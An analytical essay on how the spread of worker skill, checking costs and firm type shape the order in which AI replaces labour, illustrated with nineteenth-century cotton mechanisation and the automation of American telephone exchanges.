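# Worker Skill and the Order in Which AI Replaces Labour Across Firms and Occupations

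## How a spread of worker skill sets the point of replacement

Artificial intelligence (AI) displaces a worker when an employer or client uses it for work that a person used to do or would otherwise have done. Displacement includes layoffs, vacancies that firms never advertise, and freelance contracts that clients let lapse. Economists usually study it one occupation at a time. They break a job into tasks, estimate how many of them current AI could do, and combine the estimates into a score for the occupation's AI exposure. The score is the same for everyone in the occupation, but people in the same job differ a good deal in what they produce, and firms differ in how much of that difference they can turn into revenue. For example, one translation agency earns its money from thousands of instruction manuals, while another relies on a few people whose legal translations no rival can match.

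These differences suggest a reasonable first guess about the order of replacement: an AI that keeps improving should overtake the weakest people in an occupation first and the best last, and firms that need only ordinary work should switch to it before firms that need the best. This guess fails in several ordinary situations, which we can identify by writing down what an employer compares.

### The substitution threshold

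With a worker in place, the employer keeps the value of the worker's output minus the wage (meaning everything it costs to employ the person). With an AI in place, the employer keeps the value of the AI's work minus the cost of running it, the cost of checking it and the expected cost of the errors that slip through. Replacement pays when

**value of AI's work − running cost − checking cost − error cost > value of worker's output − wage**

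The substitution threshold is the point where an employer keeps as much from using an AI as from employing the worker. Suppose a worker produces 100 a day and costs 60, so the employer keeps 40. An AI produces only 80 but costs 5 to run, 15 to check and 10 in errors, so the employer keeps 50 and switches, although the AI does worse work. In another business, a better AI produces 110 and still costs 5 to run, but checking costs 40 and errors cost 35. The employer would keep only 30, so the worker stays. Doing better work than the person is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to replace them.

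Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a condition of this kind for a single task inside a company hierarchy. The company does better by giving the task to AI once the AI's total cost, adjusted for risk, drops below the person's. Human risk covers mistakes, absence and turnover. AI risk covers unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. They also spread the fixed cost of the system over all its uses, so a firm with a lot of identical work can cross the threshold before a small firm with the same staff. In the basic model, costs are proportional to the share of work each party does, so the cheapest one gets the whole task, and a small fall in the AI's cost can shift all of it to the AI. The model minimises the cost of a given task, so it leaves out the extra revenue that a highly skilled worker's better work brings in.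 Banerjee and colleagues add that their result does not make skilled workers generally safer or more vulnerable.

Checking the AI's answers is the least intuitive of the costs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a bound on how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can let an AI release a target share of answers and still meet a quality standard. Part of the bound grows with the inverse square of the gap between the AI's error rate and the permitted one. If the firm tolerates errors in 5 percent of answers and the AI errs in 3 percent, the gap is two points. If the AI errs in 4 percent, the gap is one point and that part of the bound quadruples. An AI that only just meets a firm's standard is therefore the most expensive to certify. A firm can spread the cost of certification over a large volume of work, but if somebody must read every answer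 before it goes out, the firm pays for checking each time.

### How much workers in one job differ

The right-hand side of the inequality requires a figure for what a particular worker produces. Researchers often lack one, so they use other measures instead. Rank by output compares people who do the same job over the same period. Tenure counts the months someone has spent in the job. Age is the easiest to get, since payroll records include it for everybody. These measures overlap because new staff tend to be younger and to produce less, but a forty-five-year-old in her second month at a call centre has little tenure and may still be the best on her shift. A finding that young workers lose out first therefore doesn't show whether employers replaced workers with poor output, saved the cost of training, or stopped hiring.

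Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, provided the classic figures based on direct measurements of output. They expressed an occupation's skill spread as the standard deviation of output as a percentage of the mean, and found about 19 percent for low-complexity jobs, 32 percent for medium and 48 percent for high. Sales jobs varied considerably more. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, assigned these three figures to unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, skilled jobs, and managerial and professional jobs respectively.

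Hunter and colleagues removed measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are. They also widened the spread to correct for range restriction. Employers have already turned away or dismissed many weak people, so current staff are more alike than the people who might do the job. The corrected figures therefore describe something closer to the pool of possible workers than to the staff an employer would actually be replacing.

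The table below shows what each spread implies if workers' output follows a normal distribution with a median of 100. The last column gives the share of workers an AI would overtake as its output rose from 76 to 124.

| Job complexity | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Workers overtaken between 76 and 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 76 | 124 | 79% |
| Medium | 32 | 59 | 141 | 55% |
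| High | 48 | 38 | 162 | 38% |

The last column is the main reason to expect skill spread to matter at all. In a simple job the same improvement in AI takes it past nearly everyone, and in a complex job past little more than a third of the staff. Occupations with a narrow spread should go quickly once they start to go, while those with a wide spread should go in stages. (How many years each stage takes is a question about the pace of AI progress, which the spread alone cannot answer.)

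The normal curve is a convenient assumption that is probably wrong at the top. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law, in which a few people produce a large share of the total, fitted far better than a normal distribution. But people in these professions compete for publications, votes and prizes, and the largest of the paper's five studies counted only researchers with at least one article in a leading journal of their field. This restriction removes the bottom of the distribution and makes the rest look top-heavy.

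Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, re-examined how performance is distributed, using 229 samples that included bank tellers, call centre staff, grocery checkers and assemblers of electrical fixtures. For 75 percent of the samples they chose a curve with an exponential tail, which has more high performers than a normal distribution but fewer extreme ones than a pure power law. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) estimates that the top tenth of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of all output. For media sales, scientific citations and start-up profits, the top tenth's share ranges from a third to nearly all. Even a quarter is more than the table implies, since a normal curve with a standard deviation of 48 would give the top tenth about 18 percent. Some of that discrepancy may be noise in the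 raw data, but the best people in an occupation are probably somewhat further above the median than the table shows, so an AI would have to improve more to match them.

### Ordinary work, star work and weak links

The value of a worker's extra output depends on the firm. Suppose the numbers in the table measure quality, and a firm's customers pay 100 for any piece of work with a quality of at least 90, but no more for better work. This firm is median-reliant, meaning that a typical worker's quality is enough. An AI of quality 95 with total costs of 30 leaves the firm 70, while a median worker on a wage of 60 leaves it 40. A worker at the 90th percentile, with a quality of 141, also leaves 40 on the same wage, but only 25 if the firm pays her 75. The best worker in a median-reliant firm is therefore no safer from replacement than her colleagues, and if her pay reflects her ability, the firm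 would want to replace her first.

In a top-reliant firm, income depends on work that only its best people can produce. Suppose customers pay 1,000 for quality of 140 and nothing for less. The AI of quality 95 is then worthless to the firm, whatever its price. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* gives the standard explanation for such demand. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* recounts, Rosen had noticed that top performers earn far more than second-rank ones, even though most consumers could hardly tell them apart. In a passage that Living Economics reproduces, he argued that a slightly better performer gets nearly the whole market when buyers do not accept several lesser talents as a substitute for one great one and technology lets a single performance reach any number of people.

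Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014), in *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, argue that changes in the nature of work have spread this pattern to ordinary companies. If so, top-reliant firms include more than film studios and law firms. Their protection from AI can end suddenly, because a star's income rests on a small lead over the next best, and copies of an AI cost even less than copies of a film. A top-reliant firm can ignore AI for years while the AI is slightly worse than the star, then lose its market once the AI is slightly better.

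Many firms fit neither description, because no worker's output reaches the customer on its own. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, defines a worker's skill as the share of a product's full value that survives the worker's step, and multiplies the shares together. In this weak-link production, ten steps at 0.99 preserve 90 percent of the value, but ten steps at 0.90 preserve only 35 percent. A firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several mediocre ones. Because a skilled worker is worth most alongside other skilled workers, firms in Kremer's model hire people of similar skill, which fits his observation that secretaries at major law firms earn more than secretaries at local ones.

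We can add AI to Kremer's model. Suppose a perfect product sells for 1,000 and an AI of quality 0.95 takes over one of the ten steps in making it. We ignore capital, and wages follow Kremer's formula.

- In a strong firm, where everyone works at 0.99, the product falls from 904 to 868. The firm saves a wage of 90 and is 54 better off before paying for the AI.
- In a weak firm, where everyone works at 0.90, the product rises from 349 to 368. The firm saves a wage of only 35, and is also 54 better off.
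- In a firm where everyone works at 0.95 the product stays the same, the wage is 60, and the firm gains 60.

The gain from replacement is greatest where the staff are about as good as the machine. This is Kremer's matching of like with like, and it contradicts the idea that the weakest workers are replaced first. But if wages don't keep up with skill, the weakest are replaced first after all. For example, if the strong and weak firms both paid 35, the strong firm would lose from the replacement even if the AI were free, while the weak firm would still gain 54.

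*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the weak-link idea to the tasks within a single job. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, the quality of each task depends on the time it gets, and the qualities multiply. If a machine takes one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Imas assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. With ten equal tasks, handing over one then raises total output once the machine reaches 39 percent of the worker's original quality on it. The threshold is 50 percent on each task if five are handed over, and 77 percent if nine are. Strict proportionality overstates the gains from automation, since the tenth hour on a task rarely helps as much as the first. Because the threshold is a fraction of the worker's own quality, an improving tool reaches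 it for weak workers before strong ones. At first, though, automating tasks this way makes workers more valuable and does not replace them.

Automating one task changes the return to automating the rest, so firms may wait a long time and then adopt several tools at once. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement, because they add up tasks that depend on each other. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ a great deal if one has its exposure in a few tasks and the other across the whole job. Imas concludes that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. A ten-million-dollar system saves the whole wage if it automates the only task left in a job, but it saves no wages if the job has nineteen other tasks. By this reasoning, a long-haul truck driver is at greater risk than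 a management consultant, although most exposure scores would rank them the other way round.

Weak links and superstars can occur in the same economy, and even in the same firm. Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* treats inputs to production as complements, so the worst step limits the result, and final consumption goods as close substitutes, so the best producer matters most. For example, an inaudible soundtrack ruins a studio's film, while a small advantage over rival films brings in a much larger audience.

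### Where skill rank stops predicting

The comparison so far has been between one AI and one worker. That is right when the number of positions is limited, as with one surgeon at the table or one lead designer on the account. Much work has no such limit. A firm that needs 10,000 invoices processed does not care how many workers or programs share them.

In that case, only cost per unit matters. In the earlier example, the worker produces 100 and costs 60, or 0.60 per unit, while the AI produces 80 at a total cost of 30, or about 0.38 per unit. If pay is proportional to output, colleagues who produce 141 or 59 also cost 0.60 per unit. The AI therefore undercuts either all of them or none, and neither skill rank nor skill spread affects which workers it replaces.

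If every worker earns the same wage of 60, AI again replaces the weakest first. The strong worker costs 0.43 per unit and the weak one 1.02, so an AI at 0.50 would displace every worker who produces less than 120. When the weakest workers in high-volume work are replaced first, it is because pay varies less than output between workers. AI could therefore replace piece-rate freelancers in quite a different order from salaried staff in the same occupation.

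Cheap checking also disrupts the order of replacement. An AI can attempt the same problem many times at little cost. If its attempts average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the best of ten will average about 146 and the best of a hundred about 175, which is above the 90th percentile of workers even in a complex job. An average AI can therefore outperform a top worker if someone can tell which attempt is best. Checking costs almost nothing for a program with a good set of tests or a proof that software can verify. For a legal strategy or a novel, however, an expert has to read a hundred drafts, and at 1 per draft the reading alone costs 100, more than the worker's wage of 60.

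The figure of 175 also holds only if the attempts are independent and the judge is perfect. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if half the variance is common to all attempts, the expected best of a hundred falls to about 153. If the attempts are independent but the judge's scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality, the chosen attempt averages about 138. Even so, top-reliant work looks much less safe when success can be tested objectively, whatever the spread of skill.

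A worker's performance alone may be a poor guide to their value in a team. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give each worker separate skill levels in coding and writing. A coder has 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is pulled towards the weaker one, so each worker scores 1.8 alone. As a team, they average 5 in each skill and have a competence of 5. An AI with 3 in both skills has a competence of 3, which is higher than either worker's but well below the pair's. Running more copies of the AI does not close the gap, because every copy has the same skills.

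The full example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators score only 1 on both skills and produce less alone than anyone else in the economy, yet they earn 2.41 (in units of what one AI copy costs to run) because larger teams work better with them. Any ranking by individual output would have them replaced first. When Imas and colleagues add an AI that matches the average human working alone, all fourteen people keep their jobs, so employment data would show no change. However, the coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because AI can be copied at will and what it produces lowers the price of everyone's output.

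Jobs do disappear in later variants, but at very different speeds. With a higher outside wage and AI working inside mixed teams, employment of specialists in one market shrinks steadily from 4.58 to zero as the AI's skill rises from 3 to about 3.3. If AI skill stays at 4 and AI copies get better at coordinating with each other, all twelve specialists stay employed until firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human ones, and then all twelve lose their jobs at once. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, in the second case, employment trends would not help anyone predict the losses, because employment doesn't fall until the human firms fail.

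### Reading an AI's level from its effect on workers

To test any of these comparisons, we need to know how good the AI is on the scale used for workers, which benchmarks rarely measure. We can estimate this indirectly from the levelling effect, the finding (first prominent in customer support) that an AI assistant raises the output of weaker or newer workers more than that of the best.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models workers who hand a task to an AI only if it does the task better than they would. If a job has a single task and the AI's level is 90, workers who produced 60 and 80 now both produce 90, while those who produced 100 and 140 carry on as before. The gains are 30, 10, 0 and 0. On a plot of gain against earlier output, the gain reaches zero at 90, which is the AI's level. An employer could then look up how many staff fall below that level.

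With two tasks, the gap between workers can shrink and then grow as the tool improves. Suppose output is the square root of the product of two skills, a weak worker has skill 60 in both tasks, a strong worker has 120 in both, and the tool helps with only one task. The gap in output starts at 60 and shrinks to about 35 as the tool reaches 120, because only the weak worker benefits from it. Beyond that, the strong worker uses the tool too, and her advantage in the other task adds more to output as the tool improves. When the tool reaches 240, the gap is about 50. So an experiment that finds levelling today may find the reverse with a better model next year.

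AI can also widen the gap between workers straight away if people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other. A brilliant analyst who scores 250 at analysis but 40 at writing, for an output of 100, gains 41 percent from a writing tool of level 80. A mediocre analyst who writes at 90 has no use for it. Benzell and Myers count ten experiments with generative AI. The gap narrowed in seven, including trials in copywriting, legal work and consulting, and widened in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. They suggest that levelling has been common because the tools were better than the worst workers but not the best, and because people with one strong mental skill usually have others. In a sample of 1,618 Americans, mathematical and verbal test scores had a correlation of 0.61. They add that hiring can remove this correlation inside a firm, because if everyone it hires is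 about equally good overall, those who are stronger at one task must be weaker at the other.

A forum post, *AI's most important number has never been measured*, orders five well-known productivity studies by the gap between the workers' existing skill and the model's ability. The idea fits the theory, but studies of different tasks and tools can be ordered to fit a theory after the fact, and nobody measured the gap beforehand.

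There are other reasons to treat the vanishing point with caution. Workers who had a bad month before the trial tend to improve anyway, which looks like levelling in any study without a control group. Workers also misjudge their tools. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, the best customer service agents got worse with AI, which could not happen if people handed over only what the tool does better. Most importantly, the method measures assistance, where a person can still reject a bad suggestion. When the AI works autonomously in the worker's place, that filter is gone and the costs of checking and errors return to the inequality, so an assistant that helps everyone below 90 may be worth much less than 90 on its own.

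### Two rival predictions

Theory suggests two possible further consequences of the levelling effect. If AI is better than the weaker half of workers in an occupation, employers might let those workers go. Or they might keep them, give them AI, and stop paying extra for the stronger half.

On the first view, AI replaces the weakest workers first and then moves up the skill distribution. Firms that rely on median workers replace staff early, while firms that rely on top workers keep theirs. Layoffs and lost contracts should fall mainly on people with low previous output. The best workers should keep their pay or see it rise, since they can still do what AI cannot, and the gap between them and everyone else should widen.

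On the second view, the best workers lose their premium first, because anyone with AI can now match them. The worker at 141 earned 75 while her median colleague earned 60. If AI lifts the colleague to 140, the employer has no reason to keep paying the extra 15. This is commoditisation, in which buyers treat workers of different skill as interchangeable and choose by price. Weaker workers may even gain employment for a while. The best workers' pay and prices fall, and the firms that rely on them lose customers who find they can get the same thing elsewhere.

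*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) offers some evidence for the second view. The study finds that AI exposure has a positive effect on average monthly wages for workers with little education, while the skill premium shrinks and eventually turns negative where competition for jobs is fiercer. It attributes this to AI lowering the barriers to coding, copywriting and data analysis, which lets less skilled people do work once reserved for others. But the study compares workers by level of education, not by performance within the same job, and its exposure scores do not establish that anyone used AI or was replaced by it.

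Both views could be right at different times or in different kinds of work. AI that assists workers favours the loss of the skill premium, because it needs a less skilled person to assist, while AI that works autonomously favours the loss of the weakest workers' jobs. Testing the two views would require data on each worker's output before AI arrived, and on pay and employment afterwards. If employment fell from the bottom while top pay held up, that would support the view that the weakest workers lose their jobs first. If top pay fell towards the median while weaker workers kept their jobs, that would support the view that the premium goes first. If strong and weak workers lost their jobs together when AI became cheaper per unit, neither prediction would hold, and skill would have had little to do with the order.

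## Cotton spinners and handloom weavers in the nineteenth century

The cotton industry of Lancashire, in north-west England, offers an early test of these predictions. The trade graded its yarn and cloth by fineness, and historians can date roughly when machines took over each grade. But these grades don't directly measure workers' skill, so if machines took over fine work late, the reason could be the skill of the workers or some physical property of the thread.

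Spinners measured the fineness of yarn by its count, which Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, defines as the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound. A pound of number 150 yarn therefore contains 126,000 yards, or about 72 miles. *Adoption Of Ring Spinning In Lancashire, 1880-1913* (2009) lists the British classes as coarse (counts up to 40), medium (40 to 80), and fine (above 80).

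Cloth differed in pattern as well as fineness. In plain cloth, the crosswise thread (the weft) passes over and under alternate lengthwise threads (the warp). Patterned or "fancy" cloth needed a second set of healds, the loops that lift the warp, and Cottontown's *The Handloom Era Domestic Textile Production* notes that this made the loom slower to set up. Calico was ordinary cloth, while cambric and muslin were fine, though even a very fine muslin could be plain.

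### How the machines worked and what they did badly

A spinning mule carries its spindles on a carriage that rolls out from a fixed frame and back again. In the cycle described in Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*, rollers feed cotton to the spindles on the way out, and the spindles twist it into thread. On the way back, the rollers stop and the spindles wind up the thread. With a hand mule, the spinner pushed the carriage back and controlled the winding himself. According to Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), one hand guided a wire that set where the thread settled on the spindle, while the other turned a screw to vary the spindles' speed.

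Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine maker, patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and a much better version in 1830. It returned the carriage and wound the yarn automatically, so the spinner only had to watch it and join broken threads. But it was expensive and wound badly for many years. Some mill owners still doubted it in the 1850s.

The power loom had a worse start. Edmund Cartwright patented one in the 1780s that took two men to operate. He spent about £30,000 on the project, according to Allen (2017) in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, but never produced a profitable loom. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a design he patented in 1802. Over the working day, his loom averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65.

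Horrocks's loom worked at about half the speed of a hand weaver, but it could compete because a factory could run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and the women who tended it earned less than hand weavers. A dressing machine, patented in 1803 and 1804, stiffened the warp with flour paste before it reached the loom. Weavers no longer had to stop to do this, and one weaver could mind two looms. At 35 picks a minute each, two looms made 70, slightly more than one good hand weaver.

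Early power looms kept running after a thread broke and had to stop whenever the shuttle ran out of weft. Inventors later found ways to stop the loom when a warp thread snapped, but Chapman points out that the usual device put extra strain on the warp, so some mills had to use stouter yarn. This made the device little use for weaving muslin. But on plain cloth, the power loom soon did better work than people. It struck every pick with the same force and produced such even cloth that dishonest manufacturers stamped "power-loom" on fabric made by hand.

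### Coarse work went first

Self-acting mules finished replacing hand mules for coarse and medium yarn between about 1850 and 1860. Hand mules remained strongly competitive for years afterwards in Bolton, Preston and other centres of fine spinning. The American Civil War then cut off Lancashire's usual cotton supply, and machine makers improved their mules to cope with short Indian fibres. After that, the hand mule's decline was certain. The secretary of the Bolton spinners' union reported in 1882 that the number of pairs of hand mules in his district had fallen from 1,300 to 516 in five years. Glasgow lost its last hand mules in about 1887.

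Schulze-Gaevernitz estimates that there were only 80 pairs of hand mules in all of Lancashire in 1883. This contradicts the union secretary's figure for Bolton, which is probably more accurate because he was closer to the machines. On either figure, hand mules survived only in the finest work by then.

Weaving followed the same order. In the first two decades of the century, power looms moved from coarse calico to medium cloth. Oldham's hand weavers felt the competition from about 1818, and a few years later the local diarist Rowbottom wrote that factories were weaving anything a power loom could weave. Bolton made finer goods, for which power looms were of little use. In 1834 the town still had 7,000 to 8,000 hand weavers, compared with 733 people working on power looms. Muslin weaving was only beginning to mechanise in the 1830s.

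Allen puts together the national figures for cotton, partly from earlier work by Geoffrey Timmins and G. H. Wood:

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms (thousands) | Handloom weavers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95 |
| 1806 | 0% | under 1 | 184 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2.4 | 208 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14 | 240 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100 | 227 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109 | 188 |
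| 1845 | 95% | 225 | 60 |
| 1850 | 97% | 250 | 43 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400 | 10 |

The first two counts of weavers are rough, because Allen estimated them from the amount of yarn available. Between 1820 and 1832, power looms' share of the cloth rose from a tenth to more than half, but the number of hand weavers hardly changed because the market grew fast enough to absorb most of the new output. The number of hand weavers then fell by nearly three quarters between 1832 and 1845.

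### Pay fell before the jobs went

Hand weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did. Cheap machine-spun yarn had created a huge demand for weavers in the 1790s, the start of what the historian Duncan Bythell and others call their golden age. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to building labourers' pay. Muslin weavers did best, and some wore top boots and ruffled shirts and travelled by coach to deliver their cloth.

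In one series that Chapman considers roughly true of a large part of the trade, the hand weaver's rate fell from 26s 8d around 1800 to 5s 6d in 1832–34 (twelve pence, d, made a shilling, s). Food prices also changed, but the rate bought only 83 pounds of provisions in the last period, compared with 281 in the first.

Power looms cannot have caused the first part of this fall. Rates dropped by 30 to 50 percent in the fifteen years to 1815, when machines wove about one percent of the cloth. The coarse branch was in trouble even earlier, and Oldham's fustian weavers were destitute by 1793. Chapman attributes this to the fact that coarse weaving took no special skill, was quick to learn, and was what people fell back on when they failed at delicate work. The number of hand weavers more than doubled between 1792 and 1820, so many more people were available to bid rates down.

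Piece rates also fell heavily for fine weavers, although no machine could yet do their work. The rate for weaving one type of cambric fell from 31s 6d a piece in 1800 to 12s in 1820. At Bolton, where the power loom was still of little use, the rate for one kind of cloth fell by four fifths, from 29s in 1797 to 5s 6d in 1834.

Fine spinners came off better, but they didn't escape either. In Manchester they earned 44s 6d a week in 1815 and 31s 7d in 1841, a drop of 29 percent, while coarse spinners went from 24s to 18s 11d, a drop of 21 percent. Fine spinners still earned much more at the end, even though the gap had narrowed. (Part of that premium paid for strength. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* uses wage records from 1788 to 1792 to show that men and women often received the same piece rates, and that men earned more because the larger mules, which spun the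 finer and better-paid yarn, took more physical effort.)

### Did skill decide the order?

The dates fit the idea that machines replace ordinary work before the best work, but they also fit several other explanations, some of which match the details better.

Low wages are the strongest rival explanation, since a machine has to be better to undercut cheap labour. Allen calculates that at golden-age wages a piece of standard medium cloth cost 300 pence to make by hand, which a power loom with a dressing machine could match at 33 picks a minute. Horrocks's loom ran at 35. If hand weavers had earned only 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the piece would have cost 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute, a speed looms did not reach until about 1820. High pay therefore helped bring in the power loom, and the later collapse in pay must have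 slowed its spread.

Historians dispute how much low pay slowed the adoption of the power loom. Allen reports that the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann found hand weaving of one cambric still competitive in the mid-1830s. According to Allen, John Lyons objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed one loom per factory weaver when each minded two. Lyons seems to be right. Witnesses in 1834 said it was common for one girl to mind two looms, and Bolton had 733 power-loom hands and 1,466 looms. The Bolton ratio is exactly two, which is suspicious, because one number may have been calculated from the other. If weavers did typically mind two looms, low pay delayed the power loom by years in ordinary cloth, and perhaps by longer in cambric.

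Irish linen comes close to a natural experiment on how wages affect mechanisation. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster was still weaving by hand in the 1840s, when power looms had already replaced most of Lancashire's cotton handloom weavers. The obvious difference was that Irish labour was cheap. Wages rose after the Famine, and power weaving spread rapidly in the 1850s, starting with the coarser cloths. The timing of mechanisation therefore seems to have depended on wages, and its order on the grade of cloth.

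Evidence from Germany supports the same conclusion. The self-acting mule became dominant in England by the middle of the century but in Germany only in the 1870s, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz. Yarn grade doesn't explain the delay, because German mills spun very little fine yarn and on that basis should have adopted the machine before English mills did. Allen describes wages elsewhere in Europe as much lower than in England. Mills in a low-wage country had less reason to adopt the machine quickly, whatever grade of yarn they spun.

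The cost of machinery slowed mechanisation in general. Lyons's model weaving mill, which Allen uses, needed 100 looms to be efficient and about £4,500 in fixed capital, of which the looms accounted for only £1,650. In spinning, cost was a greater obstacle for fine yarn because mules ran more slowly on it. Schulze-Gaevernitz found that a mule carriage in Bolton took 17.7 seconds to go out and back on number 60 yarn, and up to 38 seconds on number 200. An owner who bought a self-actor for very fine yarn therefore got about half as many trips from it as one who spun number 60. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which uses the accounts of fourteen firms, likewise finds that the self-actor's productivity gains were concentrated in counts below 40.

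Chapman explains the survival of the last hand mules in much the same way. They would have lost money at the speeds usual in Oldham, but very fine yarn has to move so slowly that one spinner could easily work a pair of mules by hand. Schulze-Gaevernitz says instead that the finest counts needed special skill. Both may be right, since Chapman calls even the delicate work of winding "mechanical". But if the slow speed kept these mules profitable, their spinners escaped replacement at least partly because of the yarn they spun.

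Breakage is harder to separate from skill as an explanation. A thin thread snaps under a pull that a thick one survives, so a machine with crude winding or a jerky shuttle does most damage to fine yarn, and careful workers are valuable for the same reason. The two explanations can be told apart only when the machine improves. Better winding on the self-actor ended most hand spinning within about twenty years, although the spinners were no less skilled than before.

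Unions may have kept machines out of fine mills, where spinners were well organised. Huberman studied M'Connel and Kennedy, a large Manchester firm that spun fine yarn, and found that its spinners controlled how the work was done and forced the firm to accept stable piece rates. Self-actors also came late to fine spinning. But Chapman reports that union demands drove some employers to buy self-actors. Hand weavers had far less power. Cuca, in *Industrial Change and the Progress of Labor in the English Cotton Industry*, describes the raises they won in 1808 as only temporary. Yet hand weaving also lasted longest in fine cloth, so fine work could hold out without strong unions.

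Unions probably had more influence on who worked the new machines. The first power-loom workers were nearly all women, helped by children, and most handloom weavers never switched to the new looms. In spinning, the self-actor's operator (the minder) kept his position and his assistants, called piecers. Lazonick (1981), in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, argues that relations between employers and workers affected both pay and the choice of machines, and notes that Lancashire employers tried and failed to undermine the minder-piecer system.

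Small markets may explain some of the delay in mechanising fancy cloth. Each new pattern required setting up the loom again, and a short order gave the owner few yards over which to spread that cost. Market size can't explain the delay for muslin, which was extremely popular but was still mechanised late.

### Who the survivors were

In 1839 government commissioners divided hand weavers' work into four classes, by whether it required neither strength nor skill, only skill, only strength, or both (or unusual skill). Weavers in the last class earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid weavers made as little as 5 or 6. This is the best evidence that skill protected people. It also shows that fine work in general was not enough to protect them, given what had happened to rates in Bolton.

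But the commissioners were classifying jobs rather than workers. However skilled a weaver of plain calico was, the power loom made the cloth more evenly. Selection among hand weavers also partly favoured the less able. Chapman writes that the average hand weaver was becoming less efficient because the most alert people left for other work and almost unemployable ones came in. Hunger and hopelessness made it worse. A person still working a handloom in 1840 might have been an exceptional craftsman or someone who could find no other work.

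On the whole, which workers lasted depended on what they made. Many of those who lasted were highly skilled, because some of their products required it, but skill alone didn't keep anybody in work once a machine could make the same cloth cheaply.

Machines took over fine work later than coarse work. Hand mules lasted some twenty to thirty years longer in fine yarn than in coarse, and the power loom reached muslin weavers perhaps fifteen or twenty years after it reached calico weavers. For a fine spinner who was already forty when the self-actor appeared, the delay effectively covered the rest of his working life, but it did not protect his son. Fancy weaving was also mechanised, and by 1889 Brooks's *Cotton Manufacturing* taught it with tappets and the dobby, mechanisms that lift the chosen warp threads automatically.

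People in the cotton trade had trouble telling work that machines could not yet do from work they would never do. In a passage reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution*, the manufacturer William Radcliffe recalled that in 1788 machines carded cotton (combed it before spinning) for all yarns up to number 40, while workers still carded by hand for the finer numbers 60 to 80. The general opinion was that machine carding "would never answer for fine numbers", but machines later took over that work too. A century after 1788, the self-acting mule was the old technology, facing competition from the faster ring frame. Leunig finds in *New Answers To Old Questions* that Lancashire was slow to switch mainly because it sold so much fine yarn, which mules still spun better.

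## Telephone operators and office clerks in the twentieth century

Lancashire's machines took over coarse work before fine work, but American telephone companies followed nearly the opposite order. They mechanised the big-city exchanges first, where operators had the most complicated work, and left small rural switchboards alone for decades. Later in the century, computers changed two clerical jobs that had looked much alike in 1980. By 2018, employment had fallen and pay had risen in one, while the reverse had happened in the other, and ranking the workers by skill would have predicted neither outcome.

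### How an exchange changed over

In 1920 most American telephone calls went through an operator, who plugged a wire into the socket for the line the caller wanted. AT&T ran most of the country's telephone service through regional companies. By the early 1920s it was the largest US employer, and operators made up about half its workforce. In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, had invented the mechanical switch that would replace them. In later versions, the caller turned a dial to send electrical pulses to the exchange, where the pulses moved selectors to complete the circuit.

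Telephone companies called the change from operators to machines a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, describe two or three years of preparation in which the local company obtained regulators' approval, installed the equipment, gave out dial telephones and drew up new numbers and directories. The cutover itself took a few minutes, while engineers cut the wires to the switchboards and connected them to the machines. In cities of up to 100,000 people, one cutover usually converted every subscriber at once.

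AT&T expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities. The rest would still handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

### Large cities first

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains the order by how much harder manual switching became as a city grew. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Calls in a large city passed through more operators, who had to reach more positions on the board and learn more exchange names. If each possible connection costs c to service, manual switching costs roughly c × Q²/2. A machine that lowers c to c′ saves (c − c′) × Q²/2, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much.

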